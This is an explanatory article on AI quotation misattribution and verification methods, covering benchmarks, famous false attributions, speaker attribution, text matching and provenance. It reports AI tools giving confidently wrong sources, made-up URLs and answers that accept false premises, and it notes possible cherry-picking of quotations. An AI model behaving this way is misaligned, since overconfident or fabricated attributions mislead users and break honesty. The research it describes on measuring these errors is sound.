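| Supplied author not named: Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Supplied author not named: all 11 models | 8% | 9% | 9% | 11% |

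Without evidence, models left out Black women about 15 percentage points more often than White men. In the second set, they left out Latino and Asian authors about 10 points more often than White authors, and Black authors about 8 points more often. Supplying the author reduced the gap between White men and Black women to about three points, mostly due to weaker models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Stronger models still showed some disparity. In the second set, GPT-5.1 failed to name the supplied author for 4% of White authors' quotations and 12% of Asian authors'.

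"Suppression" is a loaded word for leaving out the author's name. A separate instruction limited the models' answers to one sentence, which leaves little room for a name, and the team acknowledges that omitting the author is not necessarily a mistake. When they added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the prompt and supplied the evidence, accuracy was nearly perfect for every group. The differences between groups are still a real finding, because the one-sentence limit was the same for every author.

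Judging by the group figures, the names a model gives seem no more reliable when it is free to name no one. When GPT-5.1 had to name an author, about 31% of its answers were right. When it could decline, it gave about half as many names, and about 31% of those were right too. For Kimi-K2.5, the figure was about 25% in both cases.

### What newer models can recall

AttriBench was meant to be hard, and its scores understate what a current assistant can do. The models had no web search, and the team switched off reasoning, the working a model can write before it answers, or set it to the minimum where that wasn't possible. The quotations are only five to 30 words long, and some of their authors' names return barely 1,000 Google results. All the companies behind the leading models in the test have since released better ones.

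Nobody seems to have repeated the test on those, but a related experiment gives some idea of the progress. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews of machine-learning papers. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It recognised the writers from their style, their opinions and the work they referred to.

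Reasoning helped most with people the model knew slightly. On comments from Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort, while for very familiar users it stayed just under 90%. Switching off reasoning therefore probably lowered the AttriBench models' accuracy, particularly on lesser-known authors. Fable 5.2 also did better on longer texts, naming the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Quotations are far shorter than the stories in either group.

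The newer models' reports of their own confidence and knowledge also seem more reliable. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence on the public texts, it was right 87% of the time. Desai and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the names of various writers and asked how well it knew them. It then identified 92% of the stories by authors it said it knew well and under 2% of the texts by people it said it did not know at all. A verifier could ask a similar question to decide when to abstain.

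Recognising a writer's style is weak evidence that the writer produced a particular sentence. The team had Opus 5.5 write imitations of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum name, then asked the same model who had written them. For 74 of the 166 users it both knew and could identify from their real comments, the model attributed at least one of two imitations to the user it had imitated. A fabricated quotation is also an imitation, so the more it sounds like its supposed speaker, the more likely a model judging by style is to confirm it.

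### Sayings that drift to famous names

Models get common facts wrong as well as rare ones, because a false attribution may appear thousands of times in the training text.

In *You can quote them*, Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, uses the term "quotation magnets" for people who are often credited with things they never said. His political examples are Winston Churchill and Benjamin Disraeli. The quotation compiler Nigel Rees coined "Churchillian drift" for the tendency to attribute grand or belligerent remarks to Churchill.

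The joke about prepositions, "up with which I will not put," shows how a line comes to be credited to a famous person. Garson O'Toole of Quote Investigator found it in *The Strand Magazine* in 1942, where an unnamed official in "a certain Government department" writes it. O'Toole found no link to Churchill before 1945. By 1948 Ernest Gowers had credited it to Churchill in his book *Plain Words*, and now nearly everyone does. An even older example is the exchange in which Nancy Astor talks of poisoning Churchill and he retorts, a version of which appeared in a Colorado newspaper in 1899, about a fussy lady and a man with a cigar.

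Suppose that 10,000 pages in the training text credit Churchill with a joke and 50 describe its earlier, anonymous appearance in a 1942 magazine. A model that has learned those proportions perfectly will name Churchill 99.5% of the time. It is reproducing the attribution in its training text, and more training on the same pages would only increase its confidence. That confidence doesn't show whether the attribution is correct, because it reflects how consistently people repeat the claim. The magazine's date would be evidence against Churchill, but finding it requires a search for the joke's first occurrence.

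Some errors, such as "Play it again, Sam," are so famous that a model has probably also read the correction many times. The greater risk is probably with popular sayings that have been credited to a celebrity but that no one has found interesting enough to investigate.

Quotation collections, which researchers use as answer keys, can contain the same errors. AttriBench's reference labels, the answers it treats as correct, come from one such collection. Berman and colleagues threw out any quotation that the collection listed under more than one name, which will have removed many of the disputed ones. They also checked 200 of the quotations by hand and found two (1%) with the wrong author. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, but that is still too low to explain scores of 27%.

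However, that filter would miss a misattribution on which every website agrees, and a hand check might miss it too if the checker consulted the same websites. The test would then take a point from a model that correctly denied Churchill's authorship and give one to a model that repeated the myth. AttriBench has limited exposure to this problem because it takes no more than ten quotations from any author. A test made up mostly of famous sayings by famous people would be much more exposed, and people ask about those quotations most often.

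Even careful reference works have to be revised. In his own dictionary, Shapiro reported that "lies, damned lies, and statistics" was attributed to Disraeli as early as 1895. The researcher Stephen Goranson later found several earlier versions, none of them credited to Disraeli. The earliest, from 1885, has "experts" instead of "statistics," and two from 1891 are attributed to another politician, Charles Dilke. An answer key written before Goranson's search might have marked Disraeli as correct.

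### Working out who is speaking in a supplied text

Almost all of the difficulty disappears when the model has the answer in front of it. When Berman and colleagues supplied the correct quotation and author and asked directly who the author was, accuracy was close to perfect. That was an easy version of the closed task, because each quotation came with a name attached. In ordinary prose the name may be several lines away, or the writer may not give one at all:

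> "The bridge closes on Monday," Mara told Owen. "For how long?" he asked. "Until the spring." "You promised us a week."

The opening line has an explicit cue, a verb of speaking with a name. The second has a pronoun, so the reader has to work out that "he" is Owen. The last two have no cue. A reader attributes "Until the spring" to Mara because it answers Owen's question, and the complaint to Owen because it is his turn and Mara has the news. If a third person were on the bridge, the complaint could be theirs.

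Coreference resolution means working out that words such as "he" and "Owen" refer to the same person. The Guardian's *Who said what* describes how the newspaper turned to doctoral students at University College London to try it on quotations in its archive. A program could already extract the quotations, but a news story may name a minister and then call her "she" or "the minister" for the rest of the article.

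Most of the research uses novels. Wenjie Zhong and colleagues formalised the task and published a benchmark for it in 2024, before large language models outperformed other systems. *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2025) then tested the smallest version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, on 28 novels in which people had labelled the speaker of each of 37,131 quotations. The researchers gave the model passages with numbered quotations and a list of the characters and their nicknames, and asked it to name the speaker of each quotation in order. It got 90.6% right on the 22 novels that earlier researchers had used, compared with 78.5% for the best previous system.

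Llama 3 might have done well because its training data included the novels. To test this, the team replaced the speaker's name in a passage with a name that appears nowhere in the novel. If the model still gave the original name, it was relying on memory rather than the passage. The novels it had memorised best were not the ones on which it scored best overall. The team also labelled the quotations in a novel published after the model's training data ended, so it could not have been memorised. The small model got 97.9% right, and a larger version of Llama 3 made three mistakes in 1,442 quotations. That novel was evidently easy, since the older system scored 98.5% on it.

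A much smaller program has since set a new record. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) reran Llama 3 on the 22 novels under the same conditions as the competing systems, including CEQA, from Zhong and colleagues. The table shows the share of quotations each system attributed correctly.

| System | All | Name given | Pronoun or description | No cue |
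|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookNLP+ | 78.5% | 98.6% | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| CEQA | 82.6% | 98.5% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3 (small) | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| New program, 2026 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% |

Every system does well when the writer names the speaker, and Llama 3 is actually the worst of the four at this. Its advantage lies in following pronouns and conversations. The new program reads about 2,000 tokens at once and picks out every mention of a character, whether a name, a pronoun or a phrase like "the old man." It gives each pairing of a quotation *q* with a mention *m* a score, *s*(*q*, *m*), and chooses the mention with the highest score. In training, the program minimises

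*L*(*q*) = log Σ e^*s*(*q*, *m*) over all mentions − log Σ e^*s*(*q*, *m*) over mentions of the true speaker

This quantity falls towards zero as the true speaker's share of the mentions grows. Earlier programs of this type reread the surrounding text for each quotation. The new one processes all the quotations in a passage together, which makes it over 1,000 times faster than Llama 3 and more accurate, apparently because it tracks characters better over long distances.

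These scores are for texts in which somebody had already marked the quotations and listed the characters, and they leave out minor characters. Michel and colleagues also tested their program without a character list, on passages from LitBank, a collection of literary extracts. It scored 77.5 out of 100, against 68.1 for BookNLP, a standard tool for analysing books. This score measures how well a program groups quotations by the same speaker, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages in the table, but it suggests how much harder the task is without such help.

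### Sources in news stories

A verifier of news quotations gets no such help. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), researchers at Santa Clara University, tested models under more realistic conditions in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*. They gave 13 models 43 news stories, mostly from award-winning American outlets, and asked them to find every statement that the reporter had taken from a source. For each statement, the models also had to give the source's type, name and title, and the passage explaining why the reporter had included that source. Trained students had found 645 statements in the stories. When two students independently annotated six of the stories, they agreed closely.

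The hardest step for quotation checking turned out to be finding the statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 84% of them, and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found about 80%. The other ten models found between 62% and 78%. All 13 scored between 80% and 90% on names, but those scores seem to cover only the statements a model had already found, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 88% of names right after finding just 62% of the statements. Multiplying the two scores gives a rough idea of how often a model both found a statement and named its source correctly:

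| | Statements found | Names right | Both (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 85% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 88% | 54% |

By this estimate, none of the 13 models scored above 68%. They did worst at explaining why a source was in the story, where Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 56%, and Llama 4 Maverick lowest, at 28%.

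The models probably do better than this on direct quotations. Only 43% of the 645 statements contain one, and the mistakes that Vincent and colleagues describe involve indirect speech. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 all missed a sentence beginning "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests." They also missed one in which a university regent "stressed she was speaking as an individual," although GPT-4.1 returned a different sentence about her. The models had no trouble with quotation marks followed by "said" and a name. The team did not report a separate score for direct quotations, and they switched reasoning off, as in AttriBench. The models were also getting old when the results came out in February 2026.

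AI tools have already misattributed quotes in practice by misreading a supplied text, as when ChatGPT credited Zelensky with Svyrydenko's words. Software that rereads the cited article and compares the names should catch this kind of mistake. Evidence from novels suggests that such software is now good at identifying the speaker when the writer names them.

Rereading cannot catch a mistake in the document itself. Somebody has to check the document against the recording, as with the conflicting Apollo 13 transcripts.

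## Finding the original statement and comparing the words

A verifier that can search can look for the earliest record of the words and compare it with the quotation, without relying on a model's memory. The GDELT Project suggested a similar approach after its early trial of ChatGPT, in which the model would parse the text and an outside collection of documents would supply the facts.

Newer models contain much more knowledge, but without web search their answers rarely name a source. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) asked four models about 2,267 Canadian news events with web search switched off. When the training data covered the event, 74% of the answers showed at least partial knowledge of it, and 92% of those answers named no source.

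### From claim to verdict

The procedure has six steps, and something can go wrong at each of them.

1. **Extract the words, the speaker and the date.** Any of these may already be wrong, so a verifier should use them as clues and not as filters. The New York Times article on Poilievre placed his remark in March, but the speech its editors later checked took place in April. A search limited to March would have missed it.
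2. **Search for distinctive phrases.** An altered quotation may have lost its most distinctive words. Searching for "drastic pay reductions" would not find what Sharon Graham said about the Birmingham strike, whereas her name and "£8,000" probably would. It helps to try several fragments, and to try the names and numbers alone.
3. **Rank the candidates by closeness to the event.** Search engines tend to favour popular pages, so a quotation website can appear above a scanned newspaper. A recording should come first, then a transcript made from it, then reports from the same day, then later retellings. Dates can mislead here, because a web page may show when somebody last updated it.
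4. **Open the earliest or most direct record.** The few lines shown in a list of search results are not the record. If a page fails to load, a model may answer from its title.
5. **Align the texts.** The comparison has to use the words on the page, not a model's report of them. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still corrupt the data while processing the results.
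6. **Return "confirmed," "contradicted" or "not found."** The usual mistake is to treat a failed search as a contradiction.

Some software already distinguishes between those last two verdicts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) used a program called SourceVerify to check whether references were real. Each detail, such as the title or the year, scores +1 if it matches a database record, −1 if it contradicts the record and 0 if the program can't confirm it. SourceVerify agreed with 94.4% of 301 human ratings.

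The ranking step matters most when sources disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a worked example about a saying attributed to Winston Churchill, that a pessimist sees the difficulty in every opportunity. One piece of evidence attributes the line to a Rev. F. W. Cole, president of the Cardiff Free Church Council, and another attributes it to Churchill. The model answer is "False," on the grounds that the attributions conflict.

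That conclusion is premature. The second piece of evidence only repeats the claim being checked, so it should count for very little. The conflict also doesn't show who said the line first, so the verifier needs the dates. If an earlier source shows that Cole said it first, then Churchill did not coin the line, but he could still have repeated it later.

### Exact and approximate matching

In exact matching, a program checks whether the quotation appears character for character in the source. This is fast even for millions of quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) applied it to 5.4 million quotations that a model had extracted as evidence for facts about plants and animals. The main query took about eleven minutes and found 90.12% of the quotations word for word in their sources.

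That left roughly 536,000 failures, and exact matching can't show why they failed. An invented sentence fails, but so does a real one with a different kind of apostrophe. Checkers usually standardise capitals, punctuation and spacing before comparing. Anything that still fails needs approximate matching, which measures how similar two texts are.

One way to check a quotation is to search the source for short fragments of it. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, does this with four-word fragments and the full text of the King James Bible. Fragments are good for finding a passage but poor for confirming that the quotation matches it. The false version of Graham's remark contains seven four-word fragments, and one of them, "of up to £8,000," is also in the original, so a rule that accepted any shared fragment would have confirmed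 the false quotation.

A stricter rule can instead miss real quotations. *Automatic Detection of Complex Quotation Patterns in Aggadic Literature* (2025), which looks for biblical quotations in rabbinic texts, points out that a minimum match length misses quotations broken into small pieces, because no single piece is long enough. Modern quotations with words cut from the middle pose the same problem.

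Edit distance measures the whole difference. At the level of words, it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* words of one text and the first *j* words of the other. Then *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, *D*(0, *j*) = *j*, and otherwise

*D*(*i*, *j*) = min{ *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c* }

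where *c* is 0 if the two latest words are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. A program fills in a grid of these values and reads the answer from the last cell. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

"I did not approve the plan" has six words. Deleting "not" gives "I did approve the plan," which reverses the meaning, but the distance is only 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The table compares this pair with four others, ignoring capitals and punctuation between words.

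| Original | Version to check | Edits | Similarity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I did not approve the plan | I did approve the plan | 1 | 83% | Reversed |
| Good books are the warehouses of ideals | Good books are warehouses of ideas | 2 | 71% | Changed |
| they are costing jobs here in the United States | they're costing jobs here in the U.S. | 4 | 56% | Same |
| members can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 | members cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 | 6 | 50% | Roughly the same |
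| The nice guys are all over there. In seventh place. | Nice guys finish last. | 8 | 20% | A remark about particular people became a general rule |

The third pair comes from *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025), a study of matching quotations to transcripts. No similarity threshold can accept that pair and reject the first. Expanding contractions and abbreviations would raise the third pair's similarity to 100%, but would not change the score of the pair with the missing "not." A 30-word sentence that lost its "not" would still be 97% similar to the original.

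In the last pair, a famous case, the baseball manager Leo Durocher made the longer remark. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Said It?*, which summarises an essay by the quotation researcher Ralph Keyes, describes the shorter saying as that remark "boiled down to its essence." The two are only 20% similar, so a matching program would be unlikely to connect them. A person or a model has to suggest that one grew out of the other. The verifier can then report that Durocher said something related but did not use the quoted words.

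A program should compare the wording, and a model or a person should compare the meaning. A program will catch a missing "not" that a hurried reader might overlook, but it treats that the same as a missing "the." A model can recognise that "U.S." and "United States" mean the same thing, but it may also tidy up a quotation while comparing it. The program should therefore pass on both original passages with every difference marked.

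The program also has to check that the sentences are consecutive. McCammon asked GPT-5 for the last three sentences of a speech in Congress about police officers who died of causes related to the January 6 attack. It returned three accurate sentences but skipped two in between, an error that checking each sentence separately would have missed. In the speech, "That is not happening" came after a plea for a small gesture, such as a plaque, but in GPT-5's version it came after the families' wish for recognition from the people who were rescued.

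### How well AI search tools find a source

An excerpt copied word for word should be the easiest kind to trace. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran in February 2025. The testers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

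The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times, and it never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

Grok 3's score probably understates how well it searched. Of its 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and CJR says it often gave a made-up URL for an article it had identified correctly. But a dead link is still a serious failure for someone checking a quotation, because they can't open the article.

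Some tools also cited copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the originals. CJR treats this mainly as a loss of credit and readers for the publisher. A copy is often fine for comparing wording, but it may lack later corrections. The Times removed its false Poilievre quotation after 17 days, and a copy made during that time could still contain it.

A larger test a year later gave much better results on a related task. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's BBC News articles in six languages. Many questions were about a precise detail, such as a figure, a place or an exact quotation. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. But the questions were multiple-choice, and in a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by 16 to 17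 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

Most of the remaining errors came from the search. In 38.8% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it found a related source with different details. It misread the right source in only 3.3%. Three language models sorted the errors into these categories, and all three agreed on just over half of them, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the gap between search failures and misreadings is too large to be explained by sorting mistakes.

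Related sources are particularly risky for quotations. Suzgun and colleagues found that a chatbot without the right article sometimes answered questions about a speaker's specific words from general knowledge of the subject. Chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored between 19% and 70% on questions that contained a false detail, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A question about when Churchill said a line he never said contains this kind of false detail.

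Tracing a paper cited in a scientific article is harder, because the article usually describes the paper in new words. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) collected 130 excerpts from machine-learning papers and removed the single citation from each. Models working from memory named the right paper at most 18.5% of the time. GPT-4o, with tools for searching and reading papers, reached 35.3%. Human experts, limited to two minutes per excerpt, reached 69.7%. The team had excluded every excerpt GPT-4o could answer from memory, which made the test harder for that model in particular.

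Better search tools closed most of the gap. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) let the model search the text of papers, not just their titles and abstracts, and retrieve the passage around the excerpt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 45.1%. With the same tools, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 68.1%, about as accurate as the human experts.

In a newer test, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, separated finding the right paper from recognising it. A model's accuracy is the share of cases in which the paper appears among its search results, multiplied by the share of those cases in which the model picks it. These are the results on 299 passages from papers published in 2025:

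| | Paper found | Picked once found | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result of one fixed query | 35% | n/a | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 59% | 84% | 49% |
| The same model after training on this task | 68% | 88% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 90% | 64% |

Here, too, finding the paper was the harder part. The best model tested, Gemma 4 31B, got 72.0% right overall. The researchers kept only passages that returned the right paper in the first 20 results when used as a search query, so the test leaves out the hardest cases. On the other hand, they did not test the strongest models of 2026.

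### Answers that have to quote

A developer can also build the quotation check into the answering system. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model GopherCite. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google, read the resulting pages, and wrote an answer followed by a document title and a supporting quotation.

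Special symbols marked where the quotation began and ended. Between them, the software allowed the model to write only text that appeared in the retrieved documents, so the quotation had to be exact. Without this constraint, the largest model copied perfectly only about 75% of the time after its first round of fine-tuning.

Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. A second model, trained to predict the raters' preferences, scored up to 64 candidate answers and picked the best. Raters found 80% of the answers to 115 short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of the answers to 121 questions that needed an explanation. GopherCite could decline to answer if the best score was too low. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the figures for the rest rose to over 90% and over 80%.

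A real quotation could still support a false answer. The team tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and accurately quoted a page about the company's slogan.

Menick and colleagues acknowledge that a system like GopherCite can cherry-pick, for instance by quoting one study when several others failed to replicate it. Writing the answer before choosing the quotation, as GopherCite did, may add to the risk. It had access to the documents from the start, but the team did not try to ensure that the quotation was the real reason for the answer. A separate check is needed to determine whether a passage supports a claim.

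### Records that search cannot reach

A search engine covers only part of the record. Letters in an archive may never have been scanned, and newspapers may be behind a paywall. Publishers can also ask AI companies not to use crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, on their sites. The BBC does this, which may explain some results from the test by Suzgun and colleagues. Every question came from a BBC article, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of answers. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%, and the researchers suspect that Grok's crawlers are less likely to comply with such requests.

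When a chatbot can't open an article, it may be able to check an ordinary fact just as well through another outlet. But if the article is an exclusive interview, it may be the only direct record of the words, and the pages the chatbot can reach may all be retellings.

The verifier may also be unable to find a post that has been deleted. A web archive may have a copy, but only if it saved the page before the post was deleted. A screenshot is weaker evidence than an archived copy because anyone can edit one. If a post is missing from someone's account today, the verifier can't conclude that it was never there.

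Word matching can't verify a translated quotation, because two accurate translations of the same sentence may share few words. "No plan survives contact with the enemy" has been attributed to Eisenhower, Napoleon and Patton. The Wilson Quarterly traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, a Prussian field marshal, who expressed it much less concisely. A search for the short English version will mostly return the wrong names. To check the attribution to Moltke, someone has to find his German text and judge whether the English is a fair translation.

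A chatbot can also replace a source in one language with a source in another. When Suzgun and colleagues asked questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots gave the 10% to 12% found in English-language sources. If the article had been quoting a minister, the chatbots could have attributed the wrong figure to the minister.

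### When sources copy one another

A popular false quotation has the opposite problem, because too many pages seem to confirm it. John F. Kennedy credited Edmund Burke with the line that evil triumphs when good men do nothing. According to The Wilson Quarterly, nobody knows where the line comes from, and people still credit Burke because of Kennedy's authority. Anyone who cites Kennedy as evidence for Burke is relying on a speaker who lived nearly two centuries later and gave no reliable source.

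Circular sourcing occurs when a chain of citations loops back on itself. For example, a newspaper takes a quotation from a website, which then cites the newspaper as proof, and neither page leads to an original. The Columbia Journalism Review warns that a search for a famous false quotation brings up plenty of results that make it look genuine.

Extra pages are useful only if they are independent. Suppose each page has a 10% chance of being wrong about an attribution. If two pages reached it independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the second copied the first, the chance is still 10%, and more copies don't lower it. A verifier should therefore count separate origins rather than pages. If 40 websites have the same misspelling or odd omission, they probably copied from the same source.

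*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a system called provenance tracing that would automate the search for original statements. A reader could select any claim and see the chain of sources behind it. Software would break documents into single claims, follow their citations backwards and estimate the likely links where a document cites nothing. It would then score each source's reliability, marking down circular citations, and store the results in a public database.

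This is a design for a system, with no test results. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that errors could accumulate when models repeatedly build on each other's output. If a model traces each link correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will trace a chain of ten links without error only about 60% of the time. Forethought also expects high costs at full scale and thinks the system might be useful only once it is large.

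For quotations, tracing the words to their source seems more valuable than the reliability scores. The New York Times would presumably score well, but it still printed the false Poilievre quotation. A reader who could trace the quotation back to the speech would not need the score.

### Recordings, transcripts and cloned voices

A recording is usually the best evidence of what someone said, but search engines mostly work on text. Before a program can compare a quotation with a recording, speech-recognition software has to turn the sound into words. The standard measure of its mistakes is word error rate, a form of edit distance that divides the number of words replaced, dropped or inserted by the number of words actually spoken. It ignores how much each mistake changes the meaning, as edit distance does, so a transcript that drops "um" gets the same score as one that drops "not".

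McCammon matched quotations from the *Congressional Record*, the official account of debates in the US Congress, to automatic transcripts of the audio. Speech recognition turned "Rule XX" into "Rule 20" and often left out words when its confidence was low. Editors lightly correct the official record, so it isn't an exact transcript either. When the record and the automatic transcript disagree, someone has to listen to the recording.

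In the most efficient method, a program used approximate matching to pick out a short stretch of the transcript, and a model then located the quotation within it. Compared with giving the model the whole transcript of about 2,800 sentences, this raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, and cut the average cost of a correct answer from about 5.5 cents to half a cent. In a separate trial on ten transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified absent quotations 95% to 100% of the time. McCammon altered the test quotations artificially, so real misquotations may be harder to match. McCammon recommends not using a model for exact quotations.

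A transcript also has to show who is speaking. Speaker separation software, or diarization, divides the audio into short stretches, turns each into a set of numbers describing the voice, and groups the stretches that sound alike. The speakers are still anonymous at this point, so a person or another program has to add their names. Interruptions, similar voices and very short remarks cause mistakes. For example, the software can attribute a heckler's shout to the politician giving the speech. People make such mistakes too, as the conflicting Apollo 13 transcripts show.

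Voice-cloning software can also produce a recording of words the person never spoke. Comparing the voice with genuine recordings is weak protection, since the software is designed to reproduce the features being compared. The occasion is often easier to check. A public speech should have witnesses, other recordings and a longer version of the same audio. A clip of a private phone call may have none of these, in which case a verifier may have to answer "not found" however convincing the clip sounds.

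Signed provenance data can help establish where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Cameras, recorders and editing programs that support the standard attach a record of how the file was made or changed. They also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate.

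A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key signed the record and that the signed content has not changed since. It doesn't show that the words are genuine, because a recorder that signs its files would also produce a valid signature for a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker. A missing signature doesn't suggest a fake either, because most recordings never had one and websites often strip the data when users upload a file.

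A signature can't show whether words were taken out of context either. If the BBC had signed its *Panorama* programme, the signature would have correctly identified the BBC as the source of the edited clip, but viewers would still have needed the full speech to see what the editors had cut.

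## Judging whether a source supports the claim that cites it

After finding a source and matching the words, a verifier still has to judge whether the source, read fairly, supports the claim. Most research on this concerns citations in AI answers. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers for *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* and found that 75% dealt with citing evidence and only 13% with quoting it. The methods also apply to quotations, because a quotation is also evidence for a claim, and even a genuine one may not support the claim it is used for.

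### Splitting, pairing and judging

The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Pair each claim with the passage it cites.
3. Ask a model whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

Researchers call the last step natural language inference. The model that does it, called the judge, can be a small model trained for the task or a general assistant following written instructions. The judge should rely only on the passage. For example, a passage that gives no date for Apollo 13 neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the mission flew in April 1970, even though the claim is true.

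Many tests combine "contradicts" and "leaves open" into one label, "not supported." This simplifies scoring but hides a useful difference, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while a claim the source leaves open may only need a better source.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned the verdicts into two scores in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations together fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. Both scores measure the text being checked, unlike a verifier's recall and precision, which measure how well the verifier performs.

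A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the claim on its own and the claim's other citations together do. A citation counts towards precision if all the claim's citations together support the claim and the citation is not irrelevant.

Here are the scores for an invented paragraph of four claims about a library:

| Claim | What the cited passages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
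|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted in March to close the library | A: minutes recording the vote | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The mayor called the closure "a mistake" | B: an interview with the remark. C: the library's opening hours | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The closure will save a tenth of the libraries budget | D: it will save £200,000. E: the budget is £2 million | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Most residents support the closure | F: a survey in which 45% support it | No | 0 of 1 |

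Three of the four claims have full support, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 67%. Passages D and E both count because the third claim needs both figures.

If the third claim also cited a passage containing both figures, D and E would count as irrelevant under this rule, even though each supports part of the claim. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule overlooks partial support. They found that a program can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so they also scored the answers for fluency and correctness.

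### Early benchmarks

The modern work starts with *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021), which introduced a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) and a two-stage procedure for human annotators. A statement meets the standard if it is true based solely on the source.

Gao and colleagues automated a similar judgment in their benchmark, ALCE. In one comparison, citation quality depended on whether the system looked for evidence before or after answering. On one set of questions, ChatGPT scored 40% for correctness and 74% for citation recall when it was given five retrieved passages. When it answered from memory and a program then found the best-matching passage for each statement, correctness was almost the same, at 38%, but citation recall fell to 27%.

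In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested how well AI models judge whether a source supports a claim. They combined seven earlier datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score about 50%. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task scored only about 80%. Stricter prompts mostly replaced wrongly accepted claims with wrongly rejected ones.

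The team then examined 321 errors made by GPT-3.5 without the extra training. About two-thirds came from missed or misread details. In one, the source described a man as a party leader "who fell out of favor with the regime," and GPT-3.5 labeled this as support for the claim that he "became a traitor." Another 27% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model was given only an excerpt.

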